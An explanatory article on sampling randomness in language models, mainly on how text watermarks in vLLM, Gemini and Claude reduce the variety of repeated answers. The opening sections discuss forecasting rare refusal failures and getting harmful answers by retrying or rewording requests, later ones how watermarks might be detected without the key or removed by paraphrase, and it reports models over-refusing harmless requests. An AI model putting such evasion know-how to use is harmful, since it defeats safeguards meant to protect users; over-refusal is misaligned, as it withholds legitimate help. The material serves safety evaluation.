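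Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. A tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by 5/6. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 10^−4.17 and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−3.47, or one in 3,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a line fitted to the ten highest values in the test set.

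They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

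In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful sentence per substance and calculated its probability directly from the model's next-token distributions, without any random draws. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

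Their method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test set. Attackers who change their approach after studying the model break this assumption. Jones and colleagues also never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of the test set, while large services answer billions of requests a day.

### Would fixed seeds protect users?

A provider could use the same seed for every request, so that asking again returns the same refusal. This would stop the simplest attack, repeating a request until it works, but it would be a weak defence overall.

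Testing refusals with a handful of seeds works only if users cannot choose the seed. *EigenAI* (2026), for example, describes a service that makes answers exactly repeatable but lets users change the seed to get a different answer. The provider also needs batch-invariant software. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that 6.3% of greedy answers changed in an experiment that ran the same prompts again in different batches, and fixing the seed would not prevent such changes.

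Someone who gets a refusal can also reword the request. If the provider computes the seed from the prompt, new wording produces new random numbers. If the provider uses one seed for all prompts, the random numbers stay the same, but the new wording changes the model's probabilities, so the answer can still differ. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

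A fixed seed leaves the average number of refusal failures unchanged. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing to refuse each of 1,000 equally popular harmful requests. With fresh random numbers, it answers each request for about one user in a hundred. With fixed seeds, it answers about ten of the requests for every user and always refuses the other 990. Anyone who finds one of the ten can pass it on, and it will work for everybody. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes fixed outputs to stop outsiders from copying a classifier, calls the same drawback a "persistent error set".

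The repetition does help the provider's staff, who can reproduce a reported failure exactly, block it and confirm that the block works. One test of a prompt also shows what every user who sends it will get, at least until the model or the software changes, but users can write far more prompts than anyone can test.

A separate secret seed for each account would keep a failure from spreading to all users, but someone with several accounts could then retry. Larsen recommends another option, a lower temperature, for safety-critical uses. In Larsen's tests, however, lower temperatures made the labels more stable but did not make the models comply less. If a model fails to refuse a request under greedy decoding, it will fail nearly every time.

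## Ten answers from a watermark with one fixed key

A provider that marks its text with one secret key in effect uses one seed for everybody, so users who repeat a question may get far fewer different answers than the model could give. Guo and colleagues measured this loss for the watermarks in version 0.30 of vLLM, which marks every answer once an operator turns watermarking on, unless a request opts out. They found that short answers lost almost all their variety, and that every remedy they tested either restored only part of it or made the watermark harder to detect.

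### How the detector finds the mark

vLLM uses the Gumbel-max watermark that Aaronson designed with Hendrik Kirchner at OpenAI. The sampler computes R_v, the number for each candidate token v, from the key and the last four tokens of the answer, and picks the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v). vLLM computes these numbers with Philox, a generator that runs fast on GPUs. Philox is not a cryptographic function, so the cryptographic guarantees described earlier don't cover it.

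The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes R_t, the number for the token at each position t, and adds up

S = −Σ ln(1 − R_t)

A token with R_t = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, and one with R_t = 0.9 adds 2.30. In text without the watermark, R_t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a token adds 1 on average. In watermarked text the average is higher, because the sampler tends to pick tokens with high R_t.

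Sander and colleagues show that the excess grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token. For a choice between "overcast" (60%) and "grey" (40%), the average is about 1.49. A hundred such choices total about 149, whereas the total for a hundred unmarked tokens exceeds 125 only 1% of the time. If the model is 99% sure of every token, the average is only 1.05, and a hundred tokens total about 105, which is too low to show a watermark. The watermark is therefore hard to detect in short or predictable text.

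The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over keys. Under one fixed key, a stock phrase adds the same amount to the score of every text that contains it, whoever wrote it. When Guo and colleagues applied thresholds meant for a 1% rate to unwatermarked solutions to school mathematics problems, the actual rate ranged from 0.28% to 6.68%, depending on the key, the format and the type of watermark.

### Loops and copies

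A context that recurs within an answer can trap the sampler in a loop. If a film review contains "one of the best films" and later reaches "one of the best" again, the sampler will probably write "films" again, which makes the next context a repeat as well. vLLM applies the usual fix of drawing fresh random numbers when a context repeats, and the detector skips those positions.

Two answers to the same prompt match word for word unless this safeguard makes them differ. It adds fresh randomness only when a phrase recurs within the answer, and a short answer usually ends before that happens.

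vLLM builds its contexts only from tokens of the answer and fills the empty places at the start with padding. Answers to different prompts therefore share the numbers for their first token too, so their first words are not independent draws either.

### How a stock phrase brings answers back together

Once two long answers diverge, their contexts differ and so do their random numbers. But their contexts, and so their random numbers, often match again later, because answers to the same question tend to use the same phrases, especially just before the final answer.

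Suppose a model thinks about the weather before it chooses a word for the sky. One answer is about rain and another about cloud, but both end with "The best word is". These four tokens are the context in both answers, so the sampler uses the same numbers to choose between "overcast" and "grey". If the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% in both answers, the sampler always chooses the same word in both. If the probability is 60% in one and 70% in the other, the choices still agree 90% of the time, as in the comparison of two models above.

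Guo and colleagues call such phrases template funnels. To test the explanation, they varied the length of the phrase that introduces the answer and measured excess agreement, which is 0% when answers agree only as often as independent ones and 100% when they always agree. With contexts of eight tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's excess was 9% after a one-token phrase and 15–19% after phrases long enough to fill the context. Ministral-3-8B's excess rose from 2–3% to 10–11% once the phrase filled the context.

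Longer contexts make shared phrases less frequent but do not eliminate them. Removing the final phrase doesn't help much either, because a model often states its answer in the preceding sentence, again after words that the other answers share. With four-token contexts, the excess was 28% even when the phrase was a single token.

### Votes that no longer vary

In the main test, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They drew ten answers to each at temperature 1 and repeated the test with three keys. In some runs the model had to reason before answering, and in others it also had to put its reasoning and answer into JSON fields. Each cell in the table gives the result without the watermark, then with vLLM's default watermark.

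| Task | Ten identical answers | Majority answer correct | Vote share predicts correctness (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| GSM8K | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

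The last column is the chance that a correct majority answer has a larger vote share than a wrong majority answer to another question, counting ties as half. On short answers, this fell to 50%, no better than chance, because almost every winning answer with the watermark got all ten votes, whether it was right or wrong.

Accuracy fell much less, because a single answer is as good as before and only the benefit of voting is lost. On the two longer trivia formats, averaged over five models, voting over ten answers raised accuracy by 5.5 points without a watermark. With a fixed key, accuracy after voting was 6.1 points lower than it was without a watermark, which erased the entire gain. Methods that pick the best of several answers lose more. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten fell by up to 21.9 points.

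Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations, becomes less reliable in the same way. In tests by Guo and colleagues, its AUROC for predicting wrong trivia answers fell by an average of 27.8 points.

The loss on GSM8K is smaller, partly because the solutions are long enough for phrases to recur and for the answers to diverge. By the time a solution reaches "The answer is", its calculation has usually determined the number, so sharing random numbers at that point changes little.

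vLLM has a stricter setting that also ignores contexts overlapping the prompt. It draws the first four tokens with fresh random numbers, which restored the normal variety of short answers but also leaves the shortest ones unmarked. In the JSON format, where the answer comes after a shared phrase, 91% of the trivia questions still got ten identical answers. Adding a random string to each prompt didn't solve the problem either, because vLLM's contexts contain no tokens from the prompt. With that change, 81% of the short-answer questions still got ten identical answers.

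### What ten answers are worth

Guo and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that two answers agree. If the model gives each possible final answer a the probability π_a, then

P(agree) = Σ π_a² + ρκ (1 − Σ π_a²)

The sum Σ π_a² is the probability that two independent answers agree. ρ is the probability that the context at the decision is the same in both answers, and κ is the probability that the same random number is then used in both. The formula assumes that the final answer is a single token and that its probabilities are the same in both answers.

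For the choice between "overcast" and "grey", Σ π_a² is 0.52, as found earlier. If the contexts always coincide, ρ is 1. With one fixed key, κ is also 1, so the answers agree 0.52 + 0.48 = 100% of the time.

vLLM also offers the two-key method from *TextSeal*, in which the sampler picks one of two keys at random for each token. By default, it uses the second key 10% of the time. Two answers then use the same key with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and they agree 0.52 + 0.82 × 0.48 ≈ 91% of the time.

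The same quantities determine how informative a vote over K answers is. The variance of each answer's vote share is 1 + (K − 1)ρκ times what it would be if the answers were independent. For ten answers and two keys, this factor is 1 + 9 × 0.82 = 8.38, so the ten answers carry as much information as 10/8.38 ≈ 1.2 independent ones.

| Method, with contexts that always coincide | κ | Two answers agree | Ten answers are worth |
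|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Two keys, the second used 10% of the time | 0.82 | 91% | 1.2 |
| Two keys, each used 50% of the time | 0.5 | 76% | 1.8 |
| One of 16 keys, picked at random per answer | 0.06 | 55% | 6.4 |
| A different key for every answer | 0 | 52% | 10 |

With two keys, κ cannot be less than one half, because two answers use the same key at least half the time, however often the sampler picks each key.

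### Putting some randomness back

Sander and colleagues present their two keys as a way to restore variety, which is reasonable for long texts. At the default setting, any two answers have an 18% chance of using different keys at each token, so they can soon diverge. The researchers measured the trade-off between variety and detection on explanations of 400 tokens. A trivia answer has few tokens in which to diverge, and a stock phrase just before the answer can undo any earlier divergence. In the vLLM tests, two keys at the default setting still produced ten identical short answers on 69% of the questions, and the vote share predicted correctness with an AUROC of 69%. When the sampler used both keys equally often, the vote share was as informative as normal on GSM8K but not on TriviaQA.

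More variety makes the watermark weaker. The detector has no record of which key the sampler used for each token, so it computes the score under both and takes a weighted average. The formula for this average gives a signal-to-noise ratio √κ times the ratio with one key. At the default setting, the ratio is 91% as high, and a text must be about 1.2 times as long to be equally easy to detect. If the sampler uses both keys equally often, the text must be twice as long. To recover some of this loss, *TextSeal* gives more weight to tokens where a second, smaller model's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

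*GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps one key and makes the final choice partly random. The ordinary sampler adds keyed Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and takes the token with the highest sum. GumbelSoft divides these sums by a temperature τ, turns them into probabilities and draws a token at random. This is equivalent to adding fresh Gumbel noise, scaled by τ, to each sum before taking the highest.

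They compared this with two simpler methods by sending 20 prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat 50 times each. One method skips the watermark on a random share of the tokens, and the other shifts the keyed numbers by a random number of places. They measured variety with self-BLEU, which is 1 when all the answers are identical and lower when they share less wording. The table reports detection as AUROC, the chance that a marked text of 100 tokens scores higher than an unmarked one.

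| Method | Self-BLEU | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| One key, no added randomness | 1.00 | 0.908 |
| 40% of tokens unmarked | 0.69 | 0.810 |
| Numbers shifted by up to 200 places | 0.69 | 0.642 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.912 |

GumbelSoft avoids the loss in detection because the tokens it draws at random usually still have high keyed numbers. Skipped tokens carry no signal, and with shifted numbers the detector has to try every possible shift. The comparison has no row for unwatermarked answers, so it does not show how much of the model's normal variety GumbelSoft recovers.

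GumbelSoft also gives up the guarantee that a single answer follows the model's probabilities. Adding one set of Gumbel noise reproduces those probabilities exactly, but GumbelSoft adds a second set, which flattens them. With τ = 1, the probability of "overcast" falls from 60% to about 57%. In Guo and colleagues' tests with τ = 0.5, excess agreement on TriviaQA averaged only 14%, but majority accuracy was still 4.2 points below normal. Much of that loss probably comes from the flatter probabilities, which make wrong answers more likely.

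### Choosing the best of identical answers

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, had the same problem with best-of-n selection. They wanted to draw two to four watermarked answers and have a reward model pick the most truthful and harmless one. The ordinary Gumbel-max watermark made all the answers identical, so they adopted a random final draw like GumbelSoft's, at τ = 1. They calculate that this draw lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.816, close to the largest distortion possible with two candidate tokens.

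Selection hardly affected detection. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector missed 2.5% of single watermarked answers and 3.3% of those chosen as the better of two, with the same false-alarm rate. With the best of four watermarked answers, every model scored about as well on truthfulness as with single unwatermarked answers, or better. But selection would probably have improved the unwatermarked answers too, so this result does not show that selection repairs any damage the watermark did.

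Verma and colleagues also report that the Gumbel-max watermark changed how models behave. Phi-3-Mini, for example, refused many more harmless requests. This is surprising because the exact Gumbel-max rule cannot change the refusal rate averaged over keys, as long as no context recurs within an answer. But if they used one key throughout, their result may be specific to that key. Chat software normally ends every prompt with the same few tokens, which form the context for the first word of the answer, so a key that favoured the first word of a refusal would favour it on every request. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the watermark or the key caused the change.

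### Keeping the answers fully independent

Using a different key for each of the ten answers removes the coupling completely, but the detector then has to test every text against ten keys. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the detection threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the unmarked average. On GSM8K in JSON format with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of marked answers detected fell from 51.6% to 33.1%. Testing a text also took ten times as long.

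The next request reuses the same ten keys, so the collisions that Wu and colleagues describe return between requests. Their beta-watermark is designed to reduce the resulting bias.

Another way to get exact independence is to keep one key and one shared list of used contexts for all the answers to a request. The first answer to reach a context uses the keyed numbers, and any other answer that reaches it later draws fresh random numbers. No keyed number is used twice, so the answers are as independent as they would be without a watermark. But answers to one question share so many phrases that only 53% of the tokens in the GSM8K test carried the watermark, and the detector found 28.6% of the answers.

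Guo and colleagues designed SOLO to reduce this loss. It keeps the shared list but uses contexts that different answers seldom have in common. Each context is the last two tokens plus two earlier ones, called anchors. One anchor comes from the ten tokens before the last two, and the other from the twenty before those. In the sky example, both answers end with "The best word is", but one may have "rain" as an anchor and the other "cloud", so their contexts differ and both can carry the mark.

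SOLO hashes every token in the vocabulary to a fixed number and uses the token with the lowest number in the window as the anchor. An anchor at a fixed distance would be simpler, but inserting one word would change the anchor for every later position until the insertion was too far back to matter. With the lowest-number rule, the anchor usually stays the same, so inserting or deleting one token erased the mark from 5.9 positions on average, compared with 27 for anchors at fixed distances.

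SOLO marked 68% of the tokens in the GSM8K test, and the detector found 37.1% of the answers. In the table, the two TriviaQA columns are averages over five models, and the detection column is for Qwen2.5-7B at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Method | Excess agreement, TriviaQA | Change in majority accuracy, TriviaQA | Answers detected, GSM8K in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 85.4% | −6.1 points | 51.6% |
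| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 14.0% | −4.2 points | 53.5% |
| One of 16 keys at random | 4.8% | −1.6 points | 29.1% |
| A different key for each answer | −0.2% | −0.7 points | 33.1% |
| Shared list, four-token contexts | −0.1% | −0.3 points | 28.6% |
| SOLO | 0.3% | −0.2 points | 37.1% |

The small deviations in the last three rows are sampling noise, because all three methods give exactly independent answers. Guo and colleagues chose SOLO's two windows partly using the data behind the last column, but SOLO's advantage mostly held in other settings. Across 26 combinations of model, task and format, SOLO detected significantly more answers than separate keys did in 21, and significantly more than the four-token list did in 20.

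In this test, a shared list with plain eight-token contexts detected 39.9% of the unedited answers, slightly more than SOLO. After a tenth of the tokens were randomly replaced, it detected only 10.6%, compared with 14.6% for SOLO. An operator who expects few edits could therefore use the shared list, which is simpler. Both detection rates on edited text are low, however, and someone trying to remove a watermark would paraphrase the text rather than replace tokens at random.

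The experiments covered open models with up to 14 billion parameters, three benchmarks and at most ten answers per request, all at temperature 1. Guo and colleagues did not test code generation, where software often samples many candidate programs and keeps one that passes tests.

SOLO also guarantees independence only among answers to the same request. If a user asks the same question again in a second request, SOLO starts a new list but uses the same key, so a short answer comes back word for word, as it does with vLLM's default watermark. Extending the list across requests would prevent this, but fewer tokens would carry the mark as the list grew. In the GSM8K test, SOLO marked 82% of the tokens with four answers per request and 68% with ten.

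Someone who votes over short answers on a vLLM server may do better to opt out of the watermark for those requests. Little is lost, because the watermark in such answers is weak. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned briefly before answering trivia questions, the detector found the watermark in only 15.6% of the answers, even with a single key.

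## Keyed word choice in Gemini and Claude

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic began watermarking Claude's in August 2026. Claude's users cannot opt out, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes, although people who send requests to a watermarked vLLM server can. Both companies use versions of Dathathri and colleagues' SynthID-Text, which leaves a little fresh randomness in each word choice and so makes repeated answers less alike than the Gumbel-max watermark does. Tests on open models still found a large loss of variety, and neither company has published how much its own users lose.

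### A tournament between candidate words

For each new token, SynthID-Text computes a seed from the secret key and the last few tokens (four in the published experiments). The seed determines a pseudorandom 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary in each round of a knockout tournament. The sampler then draws candidates from the model's next-token distribution, often drawing the same token more than once, and pairs them at random. In each pair, a candidate with a 1 for that round beats one with a 0, and the sampler breaks ties at random. The winners advance to the next round, which uses its own set of values, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

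Suppose there is only one round, with two candidates, and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%.

| Flip for "overcast" | Flip for "grey" | "Overcast" wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unless both candidates are "grey" | 1 − 0.4² = 84% |
| 0 | 1 | only if both candidates are "overcast" | 0.6² = 36% |
| same as "grey" | same as "overcast" | as often as the model would pick it | 60% |

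The first two cases each occur a quarter of the time and the third half of the time, so the average over all keys is 0.25 × 84% + 0.25 × 36% + 0.5 × 60% = 60%, the model's own probability. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this holds for any vocabulary and any number of rounds if each match has two competitors. With three competitors, the probability of "overcast" would fall to 58.8%. They offer this as a "distortionary" setting for providers who want a stronger mark and accept some loss of quality.

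The detector recomputes the coin flips for each token of a text and averages them. In unmarked text the average is about 0.5. For the choice above it is 0.62, because the winning token has a 1 more often than a 0. Each round also makes the outcome more certain, so later rounds affect it less and add less evidence.

In general, one round turns the probability p_w of token w into

p′_w = p_w · (p_w + 2L_w + E_w)

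where L_w is the total probability of the tokens with a lower value than w, and E_w is that of the other tokens with the same value. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) gives the version for values that never tie, without E_w. The formula is useful because the published experiments use 30 rounds, and a real tournament of that length would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. The software can instead apply the formula 30 times and draw one token from the resulting probabilities. On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

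That last draw uses a fresh random number. *MirrorMark* (2026) points out that SynthID-Text therefore gives more varied answers than the Gumbel-max watermark, which always picks the same token for a given prompt and key. But after 30 rounds, the last draw has little effect on the word choice. Two answers that share the key and the context use the same word ("overcast" or "grey") 58% of the time after one round and about 97% after 30, compared with 52% for independent answers.

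The gain in variety is therefore tiny for a one-word answer. It adds up in longer ones, since two answers with 20 such choices in a row match completely only about 58% of the time. Once they differ, their contexts differ too, so they get different coin flips, at least until a shared phrase makes the contexts match again.

### Repeated context masking

Like vLLM, SynthID-Text keeps a list of used contexts and samples normally whenever one recurs. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking. Its setting K is the number of answers the list covers. With K = 1, the sampler starts a new list for every answer. With K = 10, the list also includes contexts from the previous nine answers, and with K = ∞ it includes those from all previous answers.

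A larger K gives a stronger guarantee. If each token on its own follows the model's distribution, masking over K answers gives them the same joint distribution as K independent answers. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates this theorem. With K = 10, ten one-word answers about the sky would vary as much as they do without a watermark. The model would choose the first answer using the key. The context for that answer would then be on the list, so the model would choose the other nine using fresh random numbers.

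In that example, however, nine of the ten answers carry no mark. Partly for this reason, Dathathri and colleagues used K = 1 for most of their experiments. With K = ∞, a common phrase would carry the mark only once for as long as the key was in use.

The published algorithm also counts answers across all users, in the order the service produces them. On a service with millions of users, if someone repeated a question a minute later, their first answer would be far outside a window of ten answers. To protect that person, the provider would have to keep a separate list for each user or make K enormous.

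The open-source version of SynthID-Text also uses K = 1 by default, according to *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, by ETH Zurich's SRI group. The group developed a test that finds watermarks without the key by looking for a preference that stays the same whenever a context recurs. A larger K would make that test harder, because the sampler would stop using the key in contexts the tester had already tried.

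### What the Gemini trial measured

Before the launch, Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within what chance would produce.

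They also ran a controlled comparison on 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for multi-sentence explanations. For each question, raters compared a watermarked and an unwatermarked answer from Gemma 7B side by side on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The raters showed no significant preference on any of the five, with or without ties counted.

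This is good evidence that the watermark does not make single answers worse. Nemecek and colleagues similarly found that, for prose from two open models, adding the watermark changed measured quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, the watermark lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

None of these tests would reveal a loss of variety, because nobody rated several answers to the same question as a set. If everyone who asked Gemini about the sky got "overcast", the ratings would stay the same as long as people like "overcast" and "grey" equally well. A large trial also covers so many contexts that the keyed numbers behave like fresh random numbers on average, even if the key never changes. The trial's results would be just as good if each person who repeated a question got the first answer again.

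Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge "some reduction to inter-response diversity", but report that SynthID-Text offers a better trade-off between diversity and detection than the Gumbel-max watermark.

### Ten answers from SynthID-Text

Guo and colleagues measured the reduction on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their version of SynthID-Text used 30 rounds and contexts of four tokens, and it started a new list of used contexts for each answer. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, as in their tests of the Gumbel-max watermark. The table gives averages over the five models.

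| Measure | Gumbel-max, one key | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical answers (TriviaQA, reasoning first) | 67.2% | 27.1% |
| Excess agreement between answers (TriviaQA) | 85.4% | 43.8% |
| Change in majority accuracy (TriviaQA) | −6.1 points | −3.7 points |
| Change in how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers (TriviaQA, AUROC) | −27.8 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in share of questions with a correct answer among ten (all tasks) | −8.2 points | −4.4 points |

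When the answers are independent, about 0.5% of the trivia requests in the first row return ten identical answers. The excess agreement of 43.8% means that SynthID-Text moves the answers almost halfway from independence to complete agreement.

SynthID-Text does less damage than the Gumbel-max watermark on every measure, as expected from its last random draw, but it still does too much for methods that rely on repeated answers. Without a watermark, voting over ten answers raised accuracy on these trivia questions by 5.5 points, so a loss of 3.7 points removes about two-thirds of the benefit. Guo and colleagues set a minimum standard for repeated sampling: the majority answer's accuracy may fall by at most 1.5 points, and the size of the winning vote must predict correctness about as well as it does without a watermark. SynthID-Text met this standard in one of 26 combinations of model, task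 and format.

SynthID-Text's greater variety came with weaker detection in these tests. When Qwen2.5-7B answered school mathematics problems in JSON format, the detector found 42.1% of the SynthID-Text answers and 51.6% of the Gumbel-max ones. Dathathri and colleagues had found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Gumbel-max. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Guo and colleagues used the plain average of the coin flips, while Dathathri and colleagues used a stronger score that learns from examples. SynthID-Text's advantage in the earlier study was also smaller at higher temperatures.

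Guo and colleagues did not test Gemini or Claude, and the production settings of both are unpublished. Google has not said how many keys it uses or how often it changes them, both of which affect how much variety its users lose. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next word, and such models have less variety to lose.

Nemecek and colleagues write that implementations reduce the loss of variety by varying the seed. If they mean the ordinary sampling seed, varying it would restore little variety to short answers, because in SynthID-Text that seed affects only the last draw.

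### Why Claude has a watermark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to do this. Anthropic applies its mark "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The company explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

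The post, dated 14 August, calls the method a version of SynthID-Text and says internal testing found "no impact of watermarking on the content, level of creativity, or readability". It doesn't describe these tests or give figures for them. It cites Google's live trial and the comparison by raters as outside evidence, which covered single answers. The finding on creativity may also apply only to single answers. Readers could judge each of ten watermarked stories as creative as an unwatermarked one, even if the ten stories resembled one another more than usual.

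In its post, Anthropic illustrates the method with the choice between "overcast" and "grey". It correctly explains that the key does not always favour one of them, and that the choice can change from one sentence to the next depending on the words that came before. When a question is repeated, those earlier words are the same, so the answers can lose their variety.

According to the post, the watermark does not apply where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =". A tournament has this effect without a special rule, because nearly all the candidates are the same token. The watermark is weak in code for the same reason. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests on open models, detection on code was close to chance.

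### Monopoly with the digits of pi

Anthropic compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of a die. They start at a randomly chosen digit and use the next digit for each roll. The game feels the same to them, but someone who later sees all the moves and knows pi can work out where the rolls came from.

The comparison is sound for a single game, and for a hundred games if each begins at a new random digit. But if every game begins at the same digit, every game has the same rolls, and players who make the same decisions will play the same game a hundred times.

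The published SynthID-Text method has no random starting point. To match it, the players would use a secret key and the last four rolls to find the place in pi for the next roll. All games begin with no earlier rolls, so they would all start at the same place and continue alike. The last draw in SynthID-Text's tournament occasionally breaks this pattern, as if the players threw a die instead of using pi on a few turns.

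The design by Kuditipudi and colleagues uses a long list of random numbers and starts at a random point in it. Claude's watermark could have a similar feature, but Anthropic's post mentions only the key and "a few words that come before" as the source of the numbers, which suggests that it does not.

### Which Claude models carry the mark

In August the watermark applied only to new models, but Anthropic has since extended it to older ones. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, all with the text watermark.

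| Family | Marked models | Mark may be missing with non-default sampling settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | 5, 5.1, 5.2 | none |
| Mythos | 5, 5.1, 5.2 | none |
| Opus | 3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 3, 4.5, 4.6 |
| Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 4.5, 4.6 |
| Haiku | 4.5, 5.5 | 4.5 |

The settings in the last column are temperature, top-p and top-k. A developer who needs varied answers from one of these six older models might avoid the watermark by changing the temperature slightly. But Anthropic says only that the watermark may then be unreliable, so the answers may still not be independent. This exception does not apply to the newer models.

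The mark also covers Claude's programming interface and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This matters because people who take a vote among ten answers or pick the best of them usually use software that calls such an interface. Dathathri and colleagues describe Google's deployment in the Gemini chatbots, where most people read one answer at a time.

Neither the August post nor the help page covers repeated sampling. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the context, how it assigns and changes keys, or whether it remembers used contexts beyond one answer. It has also not released matched answers with and without the watermark, which would allow a direct comparison. Detection is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and for some companies that must check their own text.

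### A test from outside

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for Claude's watermark using only prompts and answers. In the test, which is based on earlier work, the model copies a sentence containing a number and then chooses one of four fruits. If the key is fixed, numbers with the same ending should tilt the choice towards the same fruit.

In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran this test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked, in ten set-ups and found no sign of a watermark. An experiment on an open model showed one way the test could miss one. Desyatirikov changed the software so that its list of used contexts included those in the prompt. A number copied from the prompt then counted as already used, so the sampler left the next word unmarked, and the test could no longer detect the watermark even though it was active everywhere else.

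A new version of the test therefore gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked the model to write it without spaces, which should create a context absent from the prompt. The numbers differed only in their last digit. The probability that Fable would give its most common choice of fruit varied by 0.57 depending on that digit. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic yet listed as marked, it varied by 0.07 and 0.12.

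The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some digits more often than others, which could have distorted the choices. An unwatermarked Qwen model also showed a variation of 0.59 in the same test, so a large shift does not prove there is a watermark.

The best evidence came when Desyatirikov retested Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic listed as watermarked by 8 November. One of them now showed a shift as large as Fable's, with the same pattern across digits and no refusals. A natural preference for certain fruits would not explain a shift that appeared only after Anthropic switched on the watermark.

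A single key, shared by both models and kept by Anthropic for weeks, would also explain the matching pattern. A persistent preference after a given context makes repeated answers more alike, but the test does not measure how alike ten complete answers from Claude are. It also cannot distinguish one key from a small set, because an average preference can remain when a provider switches among a few keys.

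## Mode collapse and random strings placed in the prompt

If Claude gave ten identical answers to a question, the cause could be the watermark key or mode collapse, in which the model's own distribution favours a few typical answers. Mode collapse looks the same to the user as a fixed seed or key, but the model can repeat itself even when every answer gets fresh random numbers.

### Telling a narrow distribution from a single draw

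To find the cause, a tester can send the same prompt many times, with a new seed each time, and count the different answers. If there are still only a few, the distribution is narrow. If the answers vary with new seeds but not with a repeated one, the distribution is broad and the repeated seed caused the lack of variety.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78% of cases. With only 44 other answers, it gave at most 45 different numbers, whereas 200 fair draws would produce about 87. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of cases. Models from five other families also gave certain numbers disproportionately often, including 73 and 47.

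The same model answered "heads" to 85% of requests for a coin flip. A tester with only ten seeds could misjudge the model, because ten answers would all be "heads" 20% of the time. Testing 200 flips would leave little doubt that the model is biased, since it would give about 170 heads and a fair coin rarely gives more than 115.

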